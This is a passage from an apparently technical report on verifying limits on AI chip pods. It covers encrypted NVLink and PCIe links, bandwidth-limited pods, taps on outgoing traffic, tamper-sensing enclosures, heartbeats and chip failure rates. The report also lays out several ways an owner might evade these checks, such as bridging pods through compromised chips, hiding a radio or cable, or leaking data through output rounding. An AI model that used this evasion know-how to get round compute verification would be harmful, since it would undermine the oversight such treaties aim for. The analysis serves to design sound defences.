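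(900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4 per cent

which they round to 3 per cent.

| Data to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink traffic | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| Traffic to the chip's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

Petrie and Aarne's published calculation lists PCIe bandwidth as 3,000 gigabytes per second, the same as for memory, but this is evidently a misprint. That figure would give 11 per cent, whereas their result of 0.5 per cent fits the 128 gigabytes per second they list for PCIe elsewhere.

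A pod needs encryption on NVLink and PCIe but not necessarily between a chip and its own memory, so the total would be about 4 per cent, as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The H100's high integer rate comes from circuits built for multiplying matrices, which are poorly suited to AES, so a designer would add a dedicated encryption circuit. The percentage is a rough guide to the power and space this circuit might need.

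The delay can be very small. AES-GCM encrypts a series of counter values to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then combines those bits with the data in one simple operation. The chip can therefore prepare the stream before the data arrives, and send the authentication tag slightly later. A chip must never use the same key and nonce for two messages, because an attacker could use the repetition to break the protection.

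Some of the encryption hardware already exists. The H100 has AES-GCM circuits for PCIe, although Petrie and Aarne note that its implementation adds delay. NVIDIA's newer systems also encrypt NVLink traffic. Modern network cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. That is enough for most connections between racks but only a ninth of an H100's NVLink bandwidth.

A guarantee processor could replace the network card in existing machines. Amazon already uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between cloud customers. The processor could control what leaves a server through the wider network, but NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so it wouldn't detect an extra GPU connected by NVLink. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and encryption, which would be expensive to replace.

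#### Ultra Ethernet and UALink

Chips from different makers can encrypt their traffic to each other only if they use a common method. Two industry standards, UALink and Ultra Ethernet, provide for encrypted and authenticated traffic. UALink covers the fast links between accelerators within a pod, and Ultra Ethernet covers the larger network that joins servers and racks.

This kind of encryption protects a cluster's data from outsiders, but whoever manages the keys decides who can read the data. In a commercial data centre the operator manages the keys, and in a pod scheme the operator is the party under suspicion. The operator could give a key to a 65th chip, and the traffic would still comply with the standard. A pod rule would therefore also have to require that the chips never switch encryption off, that the security hardware issues keys only to chips on the permitted list, and that the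 attestation includes both settings.

### One compromised chip

AI chips often send the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne give each sender a single session key for all its recipients. A pod of 64 chips then has 64 session keys, instead of the 4,032 it would need if each sender had a separate key for each recipient. The sender also has to encrypt each message only once.

The weakness is that every member holds all the keys. An attacker who extracts them from chip 17 can read everything the other 63 chips send to it. The attacker can also impersonate any of the 63, because the same key decrypts a sender's messages and creates new ones. If the owner copies the keys into chip 65, that chip can listen to the whole pod and send data under the names of listed chips.

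To make impersonation harder, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its previous messages with its private key. Chip 65 does not have that key, so its false messages would not match the signed record. The protocol would need to allow for accidental packet loss. Signatures would not stop chip 65 from reading the data, and they would reveal a false message only after it had arrived.

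Separate keys for each pair would limit the damage further. A compromised chip would expose only the 126 sender-and-receiver pairs that include it, and it could not impersonate one member to another. But it could still act as a bridge by receiving data as a legitimate member, passing it to chip 65 over another connection, and sending back chip 65's results as its own. The other chips' cryptographic checks would not detect this.

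O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could bridge many supposedly separate pods. An owner with 100 pods of 64 chips might need to compromise only one chip in each pod, or 100 out of 6,400, to pass combined training results between them. Defeating other restrictions would require compromising every chip, so bridging the pods could take much less effort. The owner would still have to break open or subvert the hardware of those 100 chips, and each attempt might leave evidence.

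The owner may not have to compromise any chip if the encryption covers only NVLink. A GPU can send data over PCIe to the server's main processor, which can forward it to other GPUs. PCIe has about a seventh of NVLink's bandwidth on an H100, so this would be slower but still useful. The guarantee processor therefore has to control PCIe as well. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest adding delay to PCIe connections, although that could slow legitimate work.

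### Cheaper random checks

A guarantee processor might be too slow to encrypt all of a chip's traffic. Petrie and Aarne describe a cheaper alternative that authenticates a random sample:

1. When two devices connect, one privately sends the other a secret key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which future blocks of data will carry a real authentication tag. On average, this might be about one block in *N*.
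3. The sender attaches something that looks like a tag to every block, so that an observer cannot tell which tags are real.
4. The receiver checks a random selection of the real ones.

The cryptographic work falls by a factor of about *N*. If *N* is 100, the work for NVLink would take about 0.03 per cent of an H100's computing power, down from 3.4 per cent.

An attacker who alters one block would probably escape, but one who alters many would not. If one block in 100 has a real tag and the receiver checks half of those, each forged block has a 1 in 200 chance of detection. The probability of detecting at least one of *m* forged blocks is

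P = 1 − (1 − 1/200)ᵐ

| Forged blocks | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

A chip that took part in training would soon send 1,000 blocks. Even if each block were a megabyte, NVLink would carry them in about a millisecond.

The encryption circuit would have to run all the time, because if it ran only for blocks with real tags, an attacker could identify those blocks by measuring its power use. An attacker could also use a spare device to test which forgeries cause a reaction, so Petrie and Aarne suggest making each device's response to a discrepancy partly random. They also propose marking the most important blocks, such as those that describe the cluster, so that these always get a real tag.

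The larger drawback is that the data is not encrypted, so chip 65 can read all of it. The checks only stop it from sending results back under a listed chip's name. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that such a system's security is much harder to reason about. Random checks probably best suit older hardware in a pod that inspectors also visit, where a tap on a link would be hard to hide.

### Inspected pods with little outside bandwidth

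Encryption helps only if the verifier trusts the chips that perform it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to limit existing pods, based on the fixed set, that doesn't rely on their chips. Inspectors would check the cabling, and special network equipment would restrict how much data could enter or leave each pod.

The example is a pod of 128 H100s with fast internal links and a limit of one megabit per second in each direction to anything outside. The limit relies on the fact that training a model across pods requires far more outside communication than running a finished one. A pod that answers users' questions only has to receive and send text, while a pod that trains a model jointly with other pods has to exchange gradients, the numbers that specify how to adjust every parameter of the model.

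The calculation uses Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, one full set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes. Each training step took 6.2 seconds, so a pod would have to send and receive

810 GB / 6.2 s = 131 GB per second

in each direction.

For text, the calculation starts from a published rate of 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A pod of 128 GPUs would process eight times as many, or 40,000 per second. The model distinguishes about 128,000 different tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The pod therefore needs

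40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

or 85 kilobytes, about 1.5 million times less than for the gradients.

That gap is narrower in practice, because engineers can compress gradients and exchange them less often. If each method cut the required bandwidth a hundredfold, joint training would need only 13.1 megabytes per second. The proposed limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second is about 105 times lower, but still more than text requires.

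| Use of the pod's outside link | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|
| Exchanging full gradients at every step | 131 GB/s |
| Exchanging compressed gradients less often | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Receiving text for a finished model | 85 KB/s |

The MIRI draft treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits per second is 25,000 times the limit here. The difference is reasonable because the treaty's threshold is used to determine which machines belong together, while this limit is meant to keep pods from working together even if they use efficient training methods.

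An inspector would not need to see the owner's models, code or data. A hall with 10,000 chips would have 79 pods, each with a restricted connection that inspectors could examine and watch with cameras. They would also have to count the chips inside each pod, because the limit on its outside connection has no effect on a 129th chip attached to the fast links inside. A verifier could add attestation of the 128 listed chips, but would still rely on inspection to rule out an extra one.

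#### The problem of loading a model

At one megabit per second, loading an 810-gigabyte model into the pod would take about 75 days. The proposal therefore includes a switch that would occasionally allow a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to be able to see which mode the switch was in.

This exception could undermine the limit. At 400 gigabits per second, 810 gigabytes pass through in 16 seconds. That is more than 37 times the 21.6 gigabytes that could pass through in the whole 48 hours at the restricted rate. An owner could use those 16 seconds to exchange training results. A safer switch would allow fast transfers only into the pod. The pod could then load a new model but send its own results out at only one megabit per second.

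#### What an inspector has to rule out

The restricted cable must be the pod's only data connection to the outside. According to the proposal, even 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for joint training, so an owner might hide a small radio in the pod. Putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, would help. Inspectors would also have to check the supply chain of the restricted cables, in case someone had made them faster than labelled.

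The limit works poorly for images and video, which need much more data than text. Pods that produce them would need extra supervision or a higher limit. The text calculation also extrapolates from a small 16-GPU system, and large pods may process more tokens per GPU. According to the proposal, its numbers are illustrative and the right limit will probably change as training methods improve.

The proposed hardware could be ready sooner than new chips. The proposal estimates less than two years, since it needs mainly slower connections, cameras, visits and a switch whose state inspectors can check. This simplicity also makes the setup easy to reverse, because an owner who leaves the agreement can replace the network equipment and reconnect the pods. Limits inside the chips would be harder to remove.

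### Taps on every outgoing wire

A verifier can also leave the connection fast and check what passes through it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre:

1. The device intercepts traffic on every wire between the data centre and the outside world.
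2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The owner keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The owner submits the data to a secure checking facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes without showing it to the verifier.
5. The facility repeats the declared computations to find out whether they produce the recorded outputs.

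If the owner has sent out the results of an undeclared computation, the recorded traffic will not match the owner's declarations. Checking records at random keeps the workload manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, regardless of how much traffic there was.

#### Checking a device that neither side fully trusts

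The verifier needs to know that the hashes are correct, and the owner needs to know that the device is not leaking its data. The design uses optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre into two copies, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The owner can read a copy of everything sent to the verifier, recompute the hashes and confirm that the signal contains nothing else.

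The owner might also hide messages in details that the hash does not cover, such as unused fields in a packet's header or the exact time the packet leaves. The device overwrites those fields with random values and sends packets on a fixed schedule. So that neither side can choose the random values, each side commits to a number without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers and combine them.

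Some capacity to send hidden data would remain. Small rounding differences can slightly change an AI model's outputs, so the checking facility has to tolerate some variation, and an owner could use that tolerance to encode about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second this way. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be sent out in less than three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove most of this capacity, and some developers already run models that way.

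#### From the data centre to the pod

For a limit on pod size, the main difficulty is where the taps are. Cankaya and colleagues put them at the boundary of the whole data centre, so an owner could connect every pod inside that boundary without the taps recording the new links. The taps could reveal undeclared work only when its results left the building.

A pod rule would need taps around each pod. The design allows its devices to sit at lower levels of the network that leads to the outside world, but the backend network between racks also needs taps, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to later work. These taps would have to process far more data because the backend network has much higher bandwidth.

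By the same estimates, a tapped pod of 128 GPUs could leak about 26 kilobits per second through its outputs, around a fortieth of the one megabit per second that the bandwidth limit would allow for any purpose. Taps could therefore give tighter control while still letting a pod load a model quickly, if the checking facility could explain the rest of the traffic. But they would not physically stop a 65th chip from exchanging data with the pod, and the verifier might discover the exchange only in a later audit.

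The bandwidth limit needs less new technology. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their design in software and cite working examples of its main components, but still call for a hardware demonstration. They expect the demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Baker and colleagues also list network taps among the unfinished parts of AI verification. Someone has to design suitable taps or find existing ones, and develop a method for confirming from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

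Cankaya and colleagues assume that data has no other way out of the monitored area, and the bandwidth limit depends on the same assumption. Radio signals, power lines and changes in temperature can all carry data out of a facility, although often slowly. A hidden cable would be faster. Installing one would probably involve technicians, and Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers as additional ways to uncover violations. How well these work depends on how many people know about the cable and how loyal they are to the owner.

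## Detecting that a pod has been tampered with

A count of signed answers or a set of encrypted links is reliable only if nobody has interfered with the chips that produce them. An owner could change the pod's hardware by installing a hidden cable, swapping a chip, or opening an enclosure to reach a key. The verifier needs a way to detect each kind of change that matters.

| Change | Signal that would reveal it |
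|---|---|
| Altered firmware | A hash in the chip's next attestation differs from the approved one |
| A missing chip | The chip stops answering and its neighbours stop reporting it |
| A substituted chip | The new chip signs with a key that is not on the list |
| Parts moved to another board | Paired components refuse to work together |
| A cut, extended or tapped link | The echo of a test pulse changes |
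| An opened or drilled enclosure | A mesh, radio sensor or seal registers the damage |
| Loss of power | Regular "all OK" messages stop |

Attestation and neighbour reports already cover firmware and missing or substituted chips. For parts moved between boards, O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, in which components compare identifiers and will not run in an unfamiliar combination. They cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres.

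A stolen key is the most serious case, because only evidence of the physical break-in would warn the verifier.

### Evidence or automatic response

Tamper-evident hardware is suited for use against covert adversaries, who want to avoid getting caught. Overt adversaries do not mind getting caught, so tamper-responsive hardware is a better fit because it disables the chips, leaving them nothing to gain. Evidence of tampering is useful only if the owner cannot repair the damage before an inspector visits.

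O'Gara and colleagues also describe a milder setting, in which attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. Seals and ordinary attestation might be enough in that setting. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build, because they probably don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the right standard for treaties is tamper evidence of the kind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on, rather than absolute protection. The IAEA cannot physically prevent a state from diverting nuclear material, but it can make secret diversion risky. The comparison is weaker for a state that leaves the agreement openly, because an AI chip is useful as soon as its owner removes the restriction, while diverted nuclear material still needs work before it becomes a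 weapon.

### Conductive meshes

The usual sensor in a tamper-responsive enclosure is a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. The spacing between passes of the conductor limits how small a hole the mesh can detect. Designers can add sensors for light, radiation, temperature and sudden changes in voltage. Petrie and Aarne recommend using several sensors, each able to trigger the tamper response alone, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one of them.

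The circuit needs power at all times, so it has a battery. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that losing battery power should itself trigger the response. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the protection powered even during shipment, as carriers keep some goods refrigerated.

Meshes work well around small devices but are hard to extend to a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) points out that meshes are expensive to manufacture and cannot be resealed once opened. Over a large area, ageing and changes in temperature also make them less reliable.

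### Enclosures that produce their own key

In a PUF enclosure, the walls supply the random variations, instead of the memory cells inside a chip. O'Gara and colleagues outline the method, citing a 2018 design by Immler and colleagues:

1. A circuit inside the enclosure measures small electrical differences that arose when the walls were made, and derives a key from them.
2. It uses the key to encrypt the secrets inside. It does not store the key.
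3. At each start, it measures the walls again, recomputes the key and decrypts the secrets.
4. While the device runs, the circuit monitors the walls and deletes the key and the decrypted data if it detects interference.

If someone drills into the enclosure while the power is off, the next measurement gives the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted, so the enclosure needs no battery. It provides both tamper evidence and tamper response, because damage to the walls destroys the key.

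Petrie and Aarne describe several limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, so the enclosure also needs active sensors that respond within milliseconds. The key also has to protect firmware or calibration values that the chip needs to run, because otherwise a chip that loses the key can still compute, even though it can no longer sign attestations. Even then, if one employee of the manufacturer leaked the firmware, attackers might be able to revive every disabled chip.

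The error correction has to tolerate the small changes that temperature and age cause in the walls, but a very fine hole might cause an equally small change. Only drilling tests at realistic temperatures can show whether a design can tell a hole from normal variation. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested existing anti-tamper techniques extensively on the kinds of chip used for AI training.

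### Radio waves inside a server

Staat and colleagues tested a tamper sensor that uses radio waves instead of a mesh. One antenna inside a metal case transmits the waves, which bounce off the walls, boards and cables before reaching a second antenna. The received signal is a fingerprint of the interior, and it changes if someone opens the lid or inserts a probe.

The system records a reference measurement at many frequencies and compares later measurements with it. If the signal strength at one frequency was *a* in the reference and is *b* now, the difference is

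*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

This equals 0 if nothing has changed. It is about 0.005 if the signal is 10 per cent stronger and 0.2 if it has doubled. The system averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lids of an empty box and a working Dell server. The main equipment measured at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz in about a quarter of a second.

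| | Empty metal box | Running server |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 × 31 × 11 cm | 76 × 45 × 9 cm |
| Disturbances | Very few | Fans, heat and a changing workload |
| Thinnest needle reliably detected | 0.1 mm | 1 mm |
| Depth of the needle | 16 mm | 40 mm |

The server test lasted ten days, during which the processors alternated between idle and full load about every three hours, which also altered the fingerprint. Staat and colleagues therefore took 300 measurements of the untouched server under varying loads and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. This made readings with the needle much easier to distinguish from those of ordinary operation, but the two still overlapped slightly at times, and the system could not detect the needle then.

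Some parts of a case are hard to monitor. Radio waves are weak close to metal walls, so a needle had little effect in the first 10 millimetres. The server had 170 holes that a needle could enter, and the long test used the 117 in the area the antennas covered well. Staat and colleagues expect the underside of the main circuit board to be poorly protected too. More antennas would cover some of these areas, but others would need a different layout.

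The method can work in existing machines, and radio chips costing less than five dollars each gave usable results, with some loss of accuracy. After a legitimate repair, the operator can close the case and record a new reference, which is impossible with a mesh. In a pod scheme, the verifier would have to supervise this step, because an owner could otherwise record a reference with a tap already installed.

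Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes. An AI server also produces much more heat than the test machine and often contains moving coolant, so it would need its own tests. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds to this method a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves.

### Radio waves in a sealed room

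A fingerprint is harder to trust if the owner operates the equipment, because the owner could record a good measurement and replay it. Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer* compares this to putting a photograph in front of a surveillance camera. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, prevent replay by placing 20 small motorised mirrors in the room. Each mirror arrangement produces a different fingerprint, so the verifier can use arrangements as challenges:

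1. An inspector installs the mirrors and antennas, and the room is sealed.
2. The inspector sets the mirrors to many random arrangements and records the fingerprint of each. The owner must not learn which arrangements are on this list.
3. After leaving, the verifier regularly sends an arrangement from the list. The owner sets the mirrors and returns a new measurement within a short time limit.
4. If the measurement matches, the verifier accepts it and deletes that arrangement from the list.

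The verifier can add challenges that are not on the list. It has no reference answers for these, but the owner cannot tell which answers the verifier can check.

Tobisch and colleagues built a prototype, designed mainly for monitoring stored nuclear warheads, in a six-metre steel container holding empty drums. Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same arrangement of drums differed much less than measurements of different arrangements. Moving a drum by about one millimetre changed the measurements detectably, and moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

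Each of the 20 mirrors has 200 positions, which gives about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. Many of these have similar fingerprints, so Tobisch and colleagues count only eight clearly different positions per mirror, or about 10¹⁸ arrangements. An owner could not measure them all but might train a neural network to predict the fingerprints. Tobisch and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from their experiments, that this would take about 11 million measurements, or eight weeks of continuous measuring. A system that has to last for years would therefore need more than 20 mirrors, or a new setup from time to time.

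The method suits a closed room better than a working data hall, although Tobisch and colleagues mention data centres as a possible use. A technician who walked in or replaced a tray would change the fingerprint far more than moving a drum by a millimetre would. The method could protect a sealed store of spare or decommissioned chips, or a container whose pod runs without maintenance between inspections.

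### Echoes on a link

Engineers find faults in cables by sending a short pulse and measuring the echo, a method called time-domain reflectometry. A uniform cable returns almost nothing. If the cable's electrical impedance changes from *Z*₀ to *Z* at some point, the fraction of the pulse that comes back is

*r* = (*Z* − *Z*₀) / (*Z* + *Z*₀)

If someone joins a second 50-ohm cable to a 50-ohm line, the two cables in parallel have an impedance of 25 ohms, so a third of the pulse returns with its sign reversed. A probe with an impedance of 1,000 ohms reflects only about 2.4 per cent. Signals travel roughly 20 centimetres per nanosecond in a typical cable, so an echo that arrives after ten nanoseconds comes from about one metre away, because the pulse travels there and back. Similar instruments exist for optical fibre.

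An inspector could record the echo of each cable in a pod at installation, and circuits at the cable's ends could repeat the test later. The test would reveal a new branch or a longer cable, but unplugging and reconnecting the same cable can also change the echo slightly. It does not detect an extra device the owner attaches beyond the tested cable, such as on a spare switch port, so it supplements encrypted links rather than replacing them.

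### Seals and cameras

Seals are the simplest tamper-evident devices. An inspector attaches one across a door or the edge of an enclosure, records its unique features, and later checks that the same seal is there and intact. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in the monitoring of nuclear material, especially since most data centres already have cameras.

Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an imperfect seal can still expose large-scale cheating. Suppose an inspector checks every pod and recognises only one in five expertly repaired seals. If the owner has opened *n* pods, the chance of discovering at least one is

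P = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

The probability of detecting tampering is 20 per cent for one pod, 89 per cent for ten and over 99.99 per cent for 50. The calculation assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent. If the owner finds a repair that always works, the probability falls to zero.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that nuclear inspectors mostly look, count and measure, but also use weight sensors and radiation detectors to catch dummy items. At some sites, they leave equipment running unattended. A pod inspector could similarly count trays by eye and use attestation to catch a tray with a dummy chip.

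Equipment left with the owner also needs protection from tampering. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes that inspectors record how a device responds to a random sequence of settings, then repeat the sequence after the owner has had the device and look for differences. The same test could work for a camera or seal reader in a data hall.

### Heartbeats

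Between inspections, each chip can send a regular signed message, or heartbeat, reporting that its sensors have detected no tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest investigating any chip that misses a heartbeat. Like any attestation, each message needs a fresh nonce.

Heartbeats rely on the assumption that physical interference takes a chip offline for some minimum time. Call this time *τ*. If heartbeats are due every *h* minutes and the verifier allows a delay of *g* minutes, the owner can keep a chip offline for almost *h* + *g* minutes unnoticed. The verifier therefore needs

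*h* + *g* < *τ*

With heartbeats every five minutes and a two-minute allowance, the scheme detects interference that keeps a chip offline for at least seven minutes. If each message is 500 bytes, 720,000 chips produce only 1.2 megabytes of traffic per second. Tobisch and colleagues make a similar assumption about their room and suggest sending challenges about a minute apart.

The assumption is reasonable for tampering that requires removing a chip from its board. It fails for tampering that leaves the chip running, such as adding a tap to a live cable. *τ* must be measured on the actual hardware, and attackers may get faster with practice.

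Silence also has many innocent causes, including power cuts, network faults and software updates. If one chip in 1,000 went quiet for more than seven minutes on an average day, a fleet of 720,000 would produce 720 cases daily. A battery-powered sensor could monitor the enclosure during the silence and report afterwards, so inspectors would need to visit only if the sensor had also lost power or detected something. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* likewise argues that when a chip that reports its location goes offline, this proves nothing but can help officials decide where to look.

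### Where to draw the boundary

An enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole building. Its size affects cooling, repairs and how many chips a single break-in exposes.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Breaking in probably takes advanced laboratory tools | All the chip's heat has to cross the boundary |
| Server tray | Technicians can exchange the whole tray | Cables between trays remain exposed |
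| Rack | The pod's fast internal links are inside | One break-in exposes every chip |
| Building | The chips need no modification | Many people need to enter |

Cooling is hardest at the level of the chip. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. A protective layer between chip and cooler has to be thin and conduct heat well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

Δ*T* = *qL* / (*kA*)

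where *q* is the heat flow, *L* the thickness, *k* the thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Petrie and colleagues apply this to a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres behind two centimetres of copper, and get a difference of about 42 °C. At two millimetres, it would be about 4 °C.

A larger enclosure can also hold the cooler, but then air or liquid has to pass through its walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through metal-coated foam. The foam leaves no straight path for a tool, and a radio sensor could monitor its shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

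Larger enclosures also need opening more often. If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34 per cent chance of at least one failure, and one with 72 chips has a 98 per cent chance. Designers can include spare chips so that repairs inside sealed pods are less urgent.

The boundary also determines which links need encryption. A boundary around each chip leaves every link outside the chips exposed, whereas a rack enclosure protects the internal links, so encryption matters most for the cables that leave the rack. For a 72-chip pod, a rack enclosure therefore matches what the verifier wants to control. Protecting each chip's key separately would still help, because an intruder who got through the enclosure would face a second barrier.

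Ansari describes another approach, proposed by Petrie, that would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each able to switch off part of it. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one security processor, but no common enclosure would protect the blocks.

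### Two deployed examples

Hardware security modules are small computers that store cryptographic keys and perform operations with them. The American standard FIPS 140 defines four security levels for them. According to Staat and colleagues, devices at level 3 and above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. Amazon's key-management module, rated at level 3, has a hard metal case and a switch that responds when someone removes the cover. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card rated at level 4, has a protective mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature.

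In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Adapting their enclosures to GPUs would mean handling more heat, higher temperatures and many more connections.

No public evidence shows that any design withstands a state-level attacker. Petrie and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that it was unclear whether any could, and Petrie and Aarne later reached the more pessimistic view described earlier. Manufacturers also keep the details of their sensors secret, which may slow attackers but prevents outside experts from checking the design. A government is unlikely to rely on a rival's sealed box without examining how it works.

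Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, protects servers that run AI models for users of Apple devices. Apple says that it takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple's staff check it again while an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives a certificate for its keys only after this check, and users' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate.

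Apple's procedure addresses tampering during manufacture and transport, before regular heartbeats can begin. A pod scheme could use the same sequence of imaging, sealing, second inspection and certification. But Apple designs, owns and checks its own servers, so the procedure mainly protects them from outsiders. In a pod scheme, the verifier rather than the owner would have to keep the reference images, carry out the second inspection, and repeat it during the years the owner has the hardware.

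### The cost of false alarms

Consider 10,000 enclosed pods with 72 chips each, and a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 pod-years. The fleet would have ten false alarms a year. Burga values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so the chips in one pod cost $1.8 million. If every alarm destroyed a pod, the annual loss would be

10 × 72 × $25,000 = $18 million

The fleet's chips cost $18 billion, so this is 0.1 per cent of their price a year. If the response only locked the pod, an inspector could examine and release it. Suppose this takes a week and the visit costs $10,000. If the price of the chips is spread over four years, a week without the pod costs about $8,700.

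| | Lock the pod | Destroy the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one false alarm | About $19,000 | $1.8 million |
| Cost per year | About $190,000 | $18 million |
| After a real attack | The owner still has working silicon | Little of use remains, if the response is fast enough |

The average does not reflect the risk of many alarms at once. If an earthquake or a faulty batch of sensors set off 1 per cent of the enclosures, destroying the chips inside would cost $180 million in one day. An attacker might also trigger alarms to destroy a rival's chips, and Petrie and colleagues require the design to resist such large-scale attacks.

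False alarms can also hide real ones. A fleet that averages ten false alarms a year will have 15 or more about one year in twelve by chance, so five extra alarms would not prove that the owner had opened five pods, and inspectors would have to examine each case. False alarms also interrupt work. A 90-day training run on 1,000 of these pods would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one.

Locking can mean suspending the pod's network keys until the verifier approves their return. Destruction has to be irreversible. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, and antifuses, tiny elements that permanently change the circuit when activated. Capacitors could be added to existing designs, while antifuses need changes to the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne also mention nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn out critical parts, but Petrie and colleagues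 warn that reactive materials could complicate manufacturing and create safety hazards.

A lock is the better choice against a covert adversary, because the inspector who releases the pod can also look for tampering. Against an overt adversary, an inspector may never arrive, and the owner can keep trying to get past the lock. A design could use both responses, locking the chips after one unusual reading and destroying them only when several independent sensors detect a break-in. This would reduce accidental losses, but waiting for more evidence would give a fast attacker more time to disable the destruction mechanism.

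## Replacing a broken chip, and who may approve it

Some chips in every pod will fail, and each replacement changes the permitted-chip list. O'Gara and colleagues expect these swaps to be a particular challenge for fixed sets. The difficulty depends on how often chips fail. Inspectors could attend one swap per pod every few years, but several a year would call for a remote procedure.

### Failure rates

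Most published figures count interruptions to training runs. A software bug or a faulty network cable can cause an interruption, and operators clear many GPU faults with a restart, so they replace far fewer chips than there are interruptions.

The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, on up to 16,384 H100s. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the number of unexpected interruptions as 419 in 54 days. For a pod of 72 chips, that would be

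(419 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) × 72 = 12.4

interruptions a year. Meta attributed 220 of the 419 to faulty GPUs or their memory, which is equivalent to 6.5 a year in a pod, or 9 per cent of its chips.

More recent figures vary. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in late 2025. The table converts all three sets of figures to a 72-chip pod, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 2026 paper's figure.

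| Cluster | All interruptions or failures per year | GPU faults per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs (2024) | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (published 2026) | 7.6 | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs (2025) | 16.1 | 9.5 |

The range in the second row depends on how many of the faults in PCIe devices were GPU faults. Salpekar and colleagues also project a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which would mean 21 interruptions a year in a pod. Estimates from one company can therefore differ by a factor of almost three.

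Few of these faults require a new chip. Lablup reports that for the ten GPU faults in its cluster, NVIDIA's guidance was to restart the program for two, reset the GPU for six and reboot the server for two. In the two reboot cases, the GPU had dropped off its server's internal connection. If both GPUs needed replacing, a 72-chip pod would need 1.9 swaps a year at that rate, although two events are a very small sample. A single faulty server can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

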